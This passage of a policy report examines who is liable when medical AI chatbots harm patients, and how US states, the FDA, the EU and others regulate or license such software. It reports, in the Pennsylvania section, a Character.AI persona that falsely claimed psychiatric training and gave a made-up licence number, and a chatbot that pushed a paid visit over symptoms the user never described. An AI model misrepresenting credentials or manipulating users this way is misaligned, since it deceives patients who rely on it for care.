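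A clinic probably could not avoid responsibility by blaming its chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had misinformed a customer about bereavement fares, and the airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay. This was a small-claims decision about an air ticket and does not bind American courts, but a judge could easily apply the same reasoning to a clinic.

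### The company that built the chatbot

The man could claim that the developer was negligent, for instance because it released the chatbot without checking that it recognised well-known side effects. He could also bring a product liability claim, since in most US states a manufacturer is liable for injuries from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The defect can be a fault in one unit, a dangerous design or an inadequate warning. He would most naturally argue that the chatbot's design was defective, but he would usually have to show that a safer design was feasible. He would also need the logs, because the same message might get a correct answer the next time.

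First, though, he would have to persuade the court that a chatbot is a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who had relied on a mushroom encyclopedia ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product, so the publisher was not strictly liable. A chatbot's bad advice is also information. But in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida let product claims go ahead over defects in the app, though not over the ideas its characters expressed. The parties later agreed to settle, so no jury decided the matter. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive removes this doubt for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 by counting software as a product.

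Having a doctor review the AI's work can also protect the developer from liability. For prescription drugs and many medical devices, most states let the maker meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor. The developer could also argue that its mistake did not cause the injury, because the doctor could have overridden it but didn't. One of the 2026 bills that Manatt Health describes would bar that argument. Another would extend malpractice to clinicians who rely on AI negligently or excessively. A court could apply both rules to the same case, but they reflect different views of who is mainly at fault.

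### What a disclaimer can do

Many chatbot companies try to avoid liability through their terms of service. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) points out that Doctronic's disclaimer leaves accountability for errors unclear. Athni's *Regulating AI Chatbot Impersonations of Medical Professionals* (2026) adds that the company markets an AI doctor while stating that it is unlicensed and does not practise medicine.

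American courts are often unwilling to enforce a patient's promise not to sue. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), California's Supreme Court invalidated a waiver that a hospital had required a patient to sign on admission, partly because a sick person is in no position to bargain. A company's statement that it gives no medical care is harder to challenge, because it denies that the company ever owed the patient a duty. Judges look at what a company does as well as what it calls itself, so the denial may fail when the software has just renewed a prescription, but the patient would have to go to court to find out.

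The patient would be worst off if no doctor had read his case, because he could sue everyone involved and still recover nothing. If he had asked a consumer chatbot about his lip, he could sue only the developer, which wrote the terms he accepted. In the last phase planned for Doctronic, the doctor named on his prescription renewal could deny that he was ever her patient.

### The moral crumple zone

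When a doctor does sign, she may take the blame for decisions that other people made. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how responsibility for an automated system's failure can fall on a person who had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas in a moral crumple zone the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

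One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators made it worse by shutting off emergency pumps, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room didn't directly show the level of cooling water in a critical tank. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which misleadingly stayed full during the accident. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the filters, one of which clogged and set off the accident.

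A doctor who reviews a chatbot's work may face the same problem if she sees only what the system recorded. In a real clinic, the doctors who missed most of the errors planted in drafted portal messages would have been responsible for every message they sent.

Elish opens with a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Prosecutors later decided that Uber was not criminally liable, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The case also shows the limits of Elish's idea, because the blame was not simply misplaced. Police said the driver had been streaming a television programme. But Uber had given her a job in which most people would lose concentration, since the car nearly always drove itself.

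The threat of a lawsuit gives a doctor good reason to read a chatbot's summaries carefully or refuse the work, and she would have less reason to do so if courts always excused her. But the threat can't improve things she doesn't control, such as how the chatbot writes its summaries or how many cases the clinic gives her per hour. If she alone is liable, the people who control those things have less reason to fix them.

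It isn't clear that courts would put all the blame on the doctor. Elish's evidence comes from accidents and newspaper coverage of them, which shows how the public assigns blame. A patient's lawyers have a strong reason to sue the clinic and the developer as well, since both usually have more money than the doctor.

### Who regulates software that prescribes?

Lawsuits come after an injury, which regulation is supposed to prevent. In the United States, states license the people who practise medicine, while the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the drugs and devices they use but not the practice of medicine itself. State licensing boards can examine a doctor's training and conduct, but they have no established way to test software, as the FDA can. This division works well when a person makes the decision with a device's help, but software that issues a prescription is a device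 that also makes the decision.

According to KSL, a Utah broadcaster, Doctronic's executives consider their system part of the practice of medicine, which would put it under state regulation. Utah has waived its own rules for the pilot. Some experts believe the software also falls under the FDA's authority because it directly affects medical care. The executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz said, "We try not to get too deep into the weeds on the regulatory side."

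Federal law exempts decision-support software from medical device rules when it advises a health professional who can check its reasoning independently. Doctronic could argue that it qualifies in phase one, when a physician reads every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy, although the chatbot also talks to the patient. The argument would be much weaker once renewals go to the pharmacy without a physician reading them first.

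Another company, UpDoc, announced in late June 2026 that the FDA had cleared its product, which talks with patients between appointments and adjusts their doses within limits set by their own clinician. According to Manatt Health, this is the first cleared medical software that uses patient-facing language models. But an FDA spokesperson told KSL that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots. The spokesperson may have spoken before the clearance, or the FDA may not count UpDoc's product as a chatbot.

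UpDoc's design also makes it easier to say who is at fault. If the limits were wrong for the patient, the clinician who set them has to explain why, and if the software went outside the limits, the company has to explain why.

FDA review can also limit patients' ability to sue. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), patients generally can't bring state-law claims over the design of a device that went through premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review. They usually still can if the device went through clearance, a lighter process.

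### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA's latest published position is a discussion paper on generative AI devices, which it opened for comment on 18 August (FDA, 2026). The paper is neither draft nor final guidance and sets no requirements, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) quotes Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, as saying the goal is "formal policy guidance". The comment period closed on 19 October, and Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports that patients, providers and companies sent in hundreds of comments.

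The discussion paper described in Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) would rate a device's risk on two scales. One runs from giving information to acting autonomously, and the other measures how badly a wrong output could hurt someone. A chatbot that prescribes blood thinners by itself would be near the top of both.

A device that works under continuous clinician supervision would be treated differently from one that acts alone, which is reasonable if the supervision is real. But this could tempt a company to add a doctor who approves everything, since her signature might lower the rating without making the device safer.

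The FDA also proposes to test these devices somewhat like medical schools and boards test doctors, because nobody can test every message a patient might type. A developer would first test the system's medical knowledge, safety and communication outside the clinic, then show that it works in real or realistic conditions. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency may accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. Monitoring would have trouble detecting harm that leaves no trace in a patient's record.

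The FDA is also asking whether adding "talk to your doctor" makes a chatbot's advice to a patient less of an instruction. This matters because companies use such phrases to present their products as mere information. The man with the swollen lip might well have kept taking his tablets even if the chatbot had told him to talk to his doctor.

Testing software as if it were a doctor also raises a legal problem. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. If a court agreed, states would have to regulate these devices, and most have no procedure for doing so.

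### State laws on AI therapy

States have moved faster on mental health. Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 2025, lets licensed therapists use AI for administrative work and some supporting tasks, such as keeping notes. Therapists must keep "full responsibility" for everything the system produces. They may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own, engage in any therapeutic communication with clients, or detect emotions. It may draft treatment plans if they review and approve them.

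Under the Illinois law, a licensed therapist could not let a chatbot counsel her clients even if she read every message as it appeared, because only the rule on recommendations and treatment plans has an exception for reviewed work. The law is therefore stricter than the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, suggests when it describes it as a ban on AI psychotherapy without a clinician's supervision. The act has no exception for research either, so repeating the Therabot trial in Illinois could be a problem.

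The act also leaves physicians out of its definition of a licensed professional, so its limits on how professionals use AI don't apply to psychiatrists. Read literally, its ban on therapy by anyone other than a licensed professional would cover a psychiatrist's own sessions, which legislators almost certainly didn't intend.

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) bars mental health professionals, including psychiatrists, from using AI in care they provide directly to a patient. They may use it only for administrative tasks. A professional who breaks the rule is guilty of unprofessional conduct and can face discipline from her licensing board. Companies may not offer a system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as mental health care if a person did it. That wording probably leaves out general-purpose chatbots, which many people use for mental health care.

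According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2025), California's Assembly Bill 489 lets each health licensing board act against companies whose AI falsely implies that it has a licence or that a licensed person is giving the advice. The board's staff believe existing law already prohibited this for medicine. The new law removes some doubt about whether the old rules apply to developers, but a chatbot can still give bad advice without implying that it comes from a licensed source.

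Five more states passed laws on AI therapy in 2026: Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont (Becker's Behavioral Health, *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026*, 2026). Tennessee's law resembles California's but covers only mental health. The table compares California's law and the laws that have the clearest rules for professionals.

| Law | May AI hold therapeutic conversations? | What the professional must do |
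| --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois, August 2025 | No, even if a therapist supervises | Take full responsibility for permitted uses; approve any treatment plan that AI drafts |
| Nevada, July 2025 | No | Use AI only for administration; check the accuracy of session notes it produces |
| Colorado and Maine, summer 2026 | No | Take responsibility for AI-assisted work; review any treatment plan that AI drafts |
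| Vermont, June 2026 | Possibly, with a professional's approval | Review and approve the services; prescribe or recommend any medical software |
| California, January 2026 | AB 489 does not forbid it | AB 489 adds no duty to supervise |

Vermont's law leaves the most room for supervised care. Manatt Health reports that the law also makes an exception for studies under an ethics board. A Texas rule for behaviour analysts sets out how a professional should review AI-generated work in more detail than any of the laws in the table. Analysts must personally check that AI-assisted treatment material is accurate and based on evidence, and record the check in the client's file. If the AI suggests a restrictive or punishment-based procedure, they must consider whether something less intrusive would work and write down their reasons. The Illinois act, by contrast, uses the word "oversight" only in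 its title.

The Illinois law allows fines of up to $10,000 per violation and the Nevada law up to $15,000, but the money goes to the state, not the patient. A patient might still cite a violation as evidence of negligence. All these laws except California's concern mental health, so they wouldn't help the man with the swollen lip.

The Cato Institute supports laws that require disclosure but argues that bans on AI therapy infringe patients' autonomy, because adults have the right to choose whom or what to consult. It also suspects that the bans protect therapists from competition. The Nevada and Illinois laws still let people use self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy, and in practice few people will lose access to ChatGPT. But the laws, which are meant to protect patients, may cut off access to specialised chatbots with better safeguards.

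### The chatbot with a false licence number

Pennsylvania has no comparable therapy law and is using its ordinary licensing law instead. In May 2026 the state sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, a platform where users create chatbots with their own personalities. According to Athni's description of the complaint, a chatbot called Emilie said it was a psychiatrist, claimed to have trained at Imperial College London and gave a made-up Pennsylvania licence number. It also claimed the authority to assess whether medication could help a depressed patient.

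The state relies on a provision of its Medical Practice Act under which merely purporting to practise medicine counts as practising it unlawfully. Another provision lets a court order the conduct to stop even if no patient has been harmed. The state therefore does not have to prove who was injured and how, which is where a patient's own lawsuit would be most likely to fail.

But a user had created Emilie, and Pennsylvania sued only the company. The court will have to decide whether licensing law makes a developer responsible for what a language model generates from a persona that a user wrote. The platform has more than 18 million chatbots, so the company could not check each one by hand, although it could presumably stop them from giving out medical licence numbers. When Manatt Health published its survey, no court had ruled that the company broke the law.

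If Pennsylvania wins, other states that already have similar laws could use them without waiting for new legislation. The ruling would be most useful against chatbots that pretend to be human professionals. It would help less against a company that openly offers an AI doctor, because nobody is falsely claiming a licence, so a state would have to show that the software was practising medicine.

### Rules outside the United States

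European Union law comes closest to describing what an overseer needs. Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. A doctor with 200 transcripts to review and no time to open the charts would arguably not meet that description. The duties are not yet in force, because an amendment in July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for some high-risk uses and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

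Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. It said in 2023 that general-purpose language models were unlikely to count as medical devices if their developers made no medical claims. As in Nevada, a product that millions of people use for medical advice can therefore fall outside rules that apply to a smaller, specialised one. In 2025 the agency set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in health care.

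China's 2022 trial rules for online medical care prohibit what Utah is trying out. The treating doctor must write each prescription personally, and AI software may not generate prescriptions automatically or take a doctor's place in a consultation. These rules make it clear who is responsible for a prescription, but a doctor can still sign what a machine suggests without thinking about it.

### What the professions ask of their members

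Professional bodies mostly place responsibility on the clinician. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license American doctors, adopted guidance in 2024 under which a physician who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations. In its 2025 statement on AI, the World Medical Association calls for a physician to stay involved and make the final decision. The American Psychological Association, in its 2025 guidance, similarly expects psychologists to exercise their own judgement, and it warns the public not to treat chatbots as a substitute for a qualified professional.

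These documents are clearer about who is responsible than about how much of a conversation a doctor must read or how many cases she can safely review in an hour. A board could discipline a doctor who approved the lisinopril renewal without reading the transcript, but it would have more trouble disciplining one who read it for only 40 seconds because her employer allowed no more time.

The American Medical Association also wants the FDA involved, and in 2026 it called for risk-based oversight of generative AI in medicine. "Oversight" here means a regulator's control over a product, not a doctor's control over a patient's care. The association's position on developers' liability is firmer. Since 2019, it has held that companies whose autonomous systems diagnose or treat patients should accept liability for the systems' failures and carry insurance for it. If legislators adopted that policy,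 the man with the swollen lip would have someone to sue even if no doctor had seen his request.

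## Should any AI system be allowed to treat patients without supervision?

Insurance could pay for the three days that the man with the swollen lip spent on a ventilator, but a doctor who read his messages closely could have prevented them. Supporters of autonomous AI reply that many doctors wouldn't have read the messages closely, and that many patients have no doctor. They call a system autonomous if it makes decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each case, even if somebody monitors the results.

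### Patients who have no doctor

In an interview with Penn LDI (2026), the University of Pennsylvania's health policy institute, university researcher Alon Bergman described two ways AI could ease the shortage of doctors. AI can help existing clinicians see more patients, but their number still limits how much care they can give, and a faster pace may burn them out. Or AI can take over some of the work entirely, which Bergman calls the only way to add capacity in a country short of tens of thousands of physicians. Cicero Institute's *The AI Medical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from a conservative think tank in Texas, adds that delaying a remedy is also a choice, because shortages and long waits already hurt people.

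Bergman imagines a rural health centre that has lost its physicians, where a licensed AI agent takes a full history, settles routine cases and passes anything serious to a human. One doctor could serve many more patients this way, but the centre would still need a doctor. Doctronic's system escalated 28 per cent of renewal requests, and renewals are among the easier decisions in medicine. At the same rate, a centre with 100 patients a day would have 28 who needed a clinician, probably including the sickest.

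In Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026), Stanford physician N. Lance Downing welcomes anything that keeps people on long-term medicines when they can't get an appointment. He would be less pleased if AI became the default for people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, while wealthier patients kept their doctors. A state could allow autonomous AI only where clinicians are scarce, as Cicero's bill lets regulators do, but companies would then be testing their systems on the patients with the fewest alternatives.

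The access argument also assumes that AI is better than what people would do without it. The Oxford trial did not find that the chatbots of 2024 were better.

### AI alone against doctors

*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence*, a 2026 comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists eight studies that compare AI alone with doctors, and AI scored higher in all of them. The best known is from 2024 and is now mainly of historical interest. In it, Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors six written cases and let some of them use GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 per cent for diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74 per cent, but GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent.

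The table gives results from six of the eight studies.

| Task and AI model | Doctors | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnostic reasoning, six written cases; GPT-4 (2024) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Treatment decisions, five written cases; GPT-4 (2025) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Right diagnosis in the top ten, 302 published puzzles; PaLM 2 (2025) | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Second opinion at triage, 76 emergency patients; o1 (2026) | 55.3% | – | 67.1% |
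| Appropriate plan at a first visit, patient actors; Gemini 1.5 Flash (2026) | 72% | – | 95% |
| Diagnosis, 311 past emergency cases; GPT-4o and o1-preview (2026) | 78.1% | – | 87.8% |

The 2026 studies are closer to ordinary practice than the early puzzles. The second opinions in Brodeur and others' *Science* paper were on real emergency patients. Liévin and colleagues had AI and doctors manage simulated patients over several visits, with guidelines and drug formularies at hand. Ferber and colleagues had an AI agent work through old hospital cases inside a closed-off record system. It requested 53.5 per cent of the relevant procedures, compared with 38.3 per cent for doctors. Current models are newer than any in the table and would probably score higher. It is now hard to argue that doctors reason better than AI from a well-written account of a case.

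But somebody has to produce that account. The patient dialogue in Ferber's study came from discharge summaries, which doctors write after diagnosing the patient. The doctors in Liévin's study interviewed actors by text chat, which they weren't used to. None of the eight studies let AI treat patients by itself and then measured the patients' health.

In a 2025 Cedars-Sinai study, researchers compared the initial recommendations of K Health's chatbot with the doctors' final ones in 461 real urgent care visits by video. Physicians who judged both sets rated 77 per cent of the chatbot's recommendations optimal, compared with 67 per cent of the doctors'.

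K Health funded the study, and the design favoured the AI. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* points out that the judges were not blinded and that the complaints were simple, mostly respiratory or urinary. Even so, the AI's confidence was too low for it to recommend anything in 21 per cent of cases. A comparison of recommendations has to leave those cases out, but the doctors had to treat everyone.

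### Does a supervising doctor make things worse?

Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and three co-authors argue that once AI alone is consistently better than people alone, people who step in to correct its errors are likely to lower its performance. In their August 2026 *JAMA* essay, excerpted in Khosla Ventures' *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, they write that AI already rivals or beats doctors at eliciting information, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing by guideline and managing chronic disease. They expect autonomous systems to be ready for some real-world work by 2030, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026).

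The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, a hostile opinion piece, notes that co-author Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI primary care company, and that Emanuel is a venture partner at a firm with health care investments. These interests are a good reason to check their argument carefully, but they don't refute it.

The evidence partly supports them. AI alone did clearly better than doctors using AI in two of the three studies in the table that compared them, and about equally well in the third. But these doctors were using AI as an adviser, not supervising it. In the g-AMIE trial, which came closer to supervision, the reviewers' edits made diagnoses worse more often than better.

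Average accuracy is a poor measure of what a supervisor contributes. If a doctor reviews 1,000 decisions, replaces 30 good diagnoses with slightly worse ones and stops one fatal prescription, she lowers the system's average accuracy but saves a life. The g-AMIE reviewers who made some diagnoses worse also often added advice to seek more urgent care.

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, Ranji urges caution because of medicine's decades of experience with quality improvement. That field traditionally looks at how a service is organised, what its clinicians do and what happens to the patients, but the studies in the table cover only what clinicians do. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), made a weaker argument to Axios. He asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in the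 emergency room. Most people wouldn't, but that doesn't show that a doctor has to approve every low-risk treatment, such as acne cream.

### Apps that already treat people

Some software already treats patients largely without clinical monitoring. Rejoyn is a six-week programme of memory exercises and short therapy lessons that adults with depression use alongside antidepressants. Kabrel and colleagues also mention several German apps and consider the safety of such apps established. There is a precedent in diagnosis too, as in 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading them.

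These products do one fixed task. Every Rejoyn patient gets the same programme, so a trial tests more or less what later patients will use. A trial of a generative chatbot covers only the conversations its participants had, with the version the company was running at the time. The next patient may bring up something that nobody in the trial mentioned. A later change to the software can also make a good trial result out of date, as happened with Tessa.

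The apps' patients aren't on their own, either, because a clinician prescribed the app and will probably see them again.

The precedent is more useful for systems that converse freely but can take only a few actions. Doctronic's system, for example, can only renew a prescription or pass the case on. Regulators could test these few actions much as they test a fixed protocol. But an open-ended conversation still determines which action the system takes, and a permitted action can be dangerous, as a renewal was for the man with the swollen lip.

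### Performing well and answering for mistakes

The arguments so far have been about whether AI performs well enough. Even if it does, someone may still need to answer for its decisions, just as a surgeon with the best results in the country still has to explain a death on her operating table.

Accountability also does not require a person to check every case. Hospital laboratories release many routine blood results automatically, but the laboratory's director is still responsible for them.

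People treat the two claims as one partly because the supervising doctor currently does both jobs. epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, notes that regulation and liability assume a supervising human, and that insurers have no payment category for care without a clinician. If a state removes the doctor and changes nothing else, it also removes the person who would normally be held responsible.

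In *AI clinical judgment is what AI chatbots still lack*, Lazarus (2026) criticizes both Doctronic's public chatbot and the company's terms. Lazarus, a 72-year-old psychiatrist with kidney disease, asked the chatbot about his low iron stores. It didn't ask what medicines he took, and it offered him a $39 video visit "given your symptoms", although he hadn't described any. He also objected to the disclaimers in the company's 36 pages of terms. This was one conversation, and not with the renewal service, so it tells us little about how often the chatbot fails. A better model would fix the problems with the chatbot's responses, but the disclaimers would remain.

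A state could reasonably let software renew a few low-risk drugs on its own if a trial showed that patients did as well as under usual care and the company was held responsible for any who did worse. The case for letting software diagnose and treat any condition is much weaker, because the evidence comes mostly from written cases and actors playing patients.

### A licence for software

*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) proposes to deal with both questions by licensing AI much as states license clinicians. Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, says "We have crossed a threshold" in ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), and thinks Utah has in effect already licensed AI this way.

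Under the scheme Penn LDI describes, a system first passes examinations in the tasks it is meant to do. It then works under supervision in an accredited health system, a stage Penn LDI compares to a doctor's residency. Its licence specifies what it may do, for which patients and how independently. Each hospital decides whether to use it within those limits. The developer retests the system every year using updated tests. For risky functions, the supervising clinician and her institution are liable. As the system gains autonomy, liability moves to the developer.

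Bergman proposes something similar with Emanuel and Robert Wachter, the San Francisco physician who encourages his patients to use chatbots. Under their proposal, an AI would have to match the median human score on all three steps of the US medical licensing examination. Its licence would last one or two years, and a new federal Office of Clinical AI Oversight would run the system. In Bergman's rural example, the first licence might let the AI take histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe without a clinician. Utah's agreement would eventually let Doctronic do more than that.

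Examination results are the least convincing part of the case for unsupervised AI. A
 student's score is also a sign of untested abilities she gained from years around patients, but software can pass without those abilities. The *Nature Medicine* comment cites a test of 31 language models on real requests for specialist advice, in which the models' recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2 per cent of cases. The models' safety correlated only moderately with their scores on existing tests of medical knowledge.

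The residency is a better idea, but it would have to be long. If a system treats 250 patients without a serious error, its true rate of serious errors could still be about 1.2 per cent. To be reasonably sure that the rate is below one in 1,000, reviewers would need about 3,000 cases without a serious error. They would also have to notice the errors, and the doctors in the portal-message study missed most of the ones they were given. Emanuel's two papers are in some tension, because one relies on clinicians to certify that an AI system is safe and the other casts doubt on whether they can improve on it. A licensing body could avoid this problem by comparing patients' outcomes instead of asking reviewers whether they agree with the system.

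In their editorial *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) call Bressman's proposal a "clever thought experiment". They see two obstacles: deciding who is responsible and finding regulators with enough expertise.

### Can a board discipline software?

When a licensing board suspends a doctor, it stops her from harming more patients. It can also make her retrain, and her suspension may make other doctors more careful. Under Bressman's scheme, a board could put an AI system on probation, require a patch or revoke its licence, and would list disciplined systems in a public database.

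A company can easily stop an AI system by switching off every copy at once, but every patient then loses the service on the same day. Five hundred copies of one system may also all mishandle the same kind of patient, whereas 500 careless doctors would make different errors. The harm from the shared error spreads faster, but the pattern is easier to spot and a single correction reaches every copy.

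Updates are harder to handle because a developer may change its system many times between annual tests, and a board can't be sure that the version it licensed is the one that treated an injured patient. The January version of Cicero's bill would make companies keep a copy of every version, including the model's internal weights, for two years. But many medical chatbots run on another company's model, so their makers may not have the weights. The bill also requires insurance that lasts a year longer than the period in which patients can sue. In a state where that period is two years or more, a company could delete the version a patient needs as evidence while the insurance is still in force.

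Punishment can't deter software, so it has to deter the people who run the company. Bressman's scheme does this by making the developer liable. Cicero's bill requires each company to name a medical director for any system that acts on its own decisions, but the role alone doesn't make the director liable for what the system does. Like the doctors whose names go on Doctronic's renewals, the director could be prominently named without being accountable for a particular patient.

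### Utah's four models

The State of Utah's slides for its medical licensing board list four possible long-term models. The slides describe each in only about a line, so the last column is an inference.

| Model | What the state describes | Would a clinician review each case? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collaborative practice | AI works with a physician who oversees it | Depends on the agreement |
| Physician licensure | The FDA evaluates the AI's training, the state monitors a digital residency, and the licensing division enforces the rules | Probably not after the residency |
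| Clinical trial framework | Structured, monitored trials provide the evidence | Depends on the trial |
| Lifecycle management | Regulators watch for harm, bias and declining performance for as long as the system is in use | Not necessarily |

These models could be combined. A trial could supply the evidence for a licence, and monitoring could show when to withdraw it. The state called the models "hypotheses" and asked the board to help evaluate them. Its current pilots start like collaborative practice and end like lifecycle management, with no randomised trial in between.

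### The Cicero bill

Cicero's bill would create a new type of health care provider, a company licensed to run clinical AI. Its licence would state how much autonomy the system has. The highest level, L3, would let AI diagnose, treat or prescribe without a human supervising each case. Every company would start with a provisional licence of up to two years.

The bill deals with accountability better than Utah's original agreement with Doctronic. Anyone who reasonably relies on a licensed service becomes its patient and is owed the usual duty of care. The company must carry malpractice insurance comparable to a human specialist's, plus a bond of at least $50,000. These rules would make it much harder to offer treatment while denying any responsibility for it.

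The bill is much weaker on proof of safety. Regulators can choose whether to require physicians to review a number of cases first. If regulators miss their deadline, usually 90 days after the application is complete, the company automatically gets a provisional licence for up to 90 days. It only has to swear that it meets the minimum requirements, and nothing in that clause excludes L3 systems. The bill also presumes that AI services are authorised unless someone identifies a specific risk backed by data, which won't exist yet for a new system. During the provisional period, when patients take the most risk, the bill limits damages for pain and suffering unless the company was grossly negligent or worse.

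The Cicero Institute's short paper *The AI Clinical Services Act* argues for the bill as a way to bring unregulated consumer apps under supervision. But the bill requires no licence for AI that only advises patients about preventive care or about chronic and non-critical conditions. This exemption must cover a large part of what people ask ChatGPT about their health.

Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), in its revised text of 17 August, would create a nine-member advisory board with four licensed clinicians and leave final decisions to a state official. Under the January version, an 11-member board with one seat for a physician would have regulated these companies.

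### Who supports these bills, and where they stand

The venture capitalist Joe Lonsdale founded the Cicero Institute. The American Legislative Exchange Council, a network of conservative state legislators and businesses, has posted a closely matching draft, the *Clinical AI Services Act*. The council posts members' drafts before its task forces vote on them, so the posting alone doesn't show that it endorses the bill.

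Iowa and Idaho legislators introduced versions in March 2026. At a hearing in Iowa, only Cicero's lobbyist spoke in favour, according to Iowa Public Radio (2026). A lobbyist for independent physicians objected that a trained human should act as a safety check, especially while the models are so new. In Idaho, opposition also came from the right. Miller (2026), in *House Bill 945*, rated the bill minus 6 for the Idaho Freedom Foundation, which favours smaller government, and objected to the new state board. Both bills were still in committee in May, according to BillTrack50's *IA HSB766* (2026) and FastDemocracy's *H 945* (2026).

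The AMA has moved in the opposite direction. In June 2026 it adopted a policy against using autonomous or semi-autonomous AI as a substitute for physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *From Medicaid work requirement exemptions to AI safeguards in coverage*. AMA's *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (2026), a resolution one member proposed in March, would go further by having the association draft laws against independent licences for AI. It also quotes existing AMA policy, which generally calls for a "qualified human" to be involved in medical decisions and defines that person as a licensed physician. Read strictly, that definition excludes the pharmacists at Kaiser Permanente who monitored refill patients better than physicians did. Cicero's suspicion that doctors are partly protecting their own market therefore has some basis, although the companies that would hold these licences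 also have a market to protect.

In Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025 (H.R. 238) would let AI qualify as a practitioner that can prescribe drugs. Bressman and colleagues note that no human would have to sign off. The system would need both FDA authorisation and the state's permission, so the bill alone wouldn't allow AI prescribing in every state. The bill doesn't require a supervised residency or specify who must compensate patients harmed by the AI's prescriptions. More than a year after the bill reached the House, the AMA resolution still described it only as introduced. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027.

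## How can supervision be designed so that it works?

Most people who want AI to treat patients on its own still propose supervising it first, as Utah does in its pilots. A promise to keep a "human in the loop" is too vague to ensure careful review, because a company could meet it with a doctor who approves 200 transcripts in a shift. An outsider could check a more specific promise, such as one that a named clinician will read the whole conversation before a blood thinner renewal goes to the pharmacy, will have at least five minutes to do so, and can refuse the renewal without asking anyone.

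*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) sets out a general framework in which an organisation writes down who oversees the system, how often, how they judge risk and what they may do about it. In its radiology example, doctors may accept, reject or ignore the AI's output, but fixed escalation rules apply to critical findings. Others can inspect a written plan, but the supervision it describes may still not work. The table lists requirements for a medical chatbot, with the evidence for each.

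| Requirement | How an outsider could check it | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Escalation rules for named dangers | Run test conversations and count misses and false alarms | Tested for suicide risk; staff often couldn't reach the patient |
| A named clinician who can refuse | Look for names, times and refusals in the log | Used in trials, but not compared with other arrangements |
| A cap on cases per reviewer | Compare caseloads and reading times with the cap | Apparently untested for chatbots |
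| Seeded test errors | Count how many the reviewer catches | Used in experiments to measure reviewers; apparently untested as a routine safeguard |
| Access to the full transcript | Open some cases on the reviewer's screen | Used in trials; its separate effect is unknown |
| Entry into the patient's record | Look for the conversation in patients' charts | Mostly proposed |
| Disclosure to the patient | Ask patients who they think reads their messages | A few interviews |
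| Incident reporting | Trace known incidents through the system | Required in some pilots; effect unknown |
| Fresh tests after updates | Compare results for each version | Suitable tests exist; no evidence yet that repeating them prevents harm |

### Matching supervision to risk

Clinicians' time is scarce, so a service should spend most of it where a mistake would do the most harm. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Designing and evaluating large language model-enabled clinical decision support for heart failure*, consider it too vague to require a human in the loop for every output. They propose four levels:

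- **Low risk:** The software acts by itself, for example by sending education material from an approved template. It keeps a log, and a clinician can override it.
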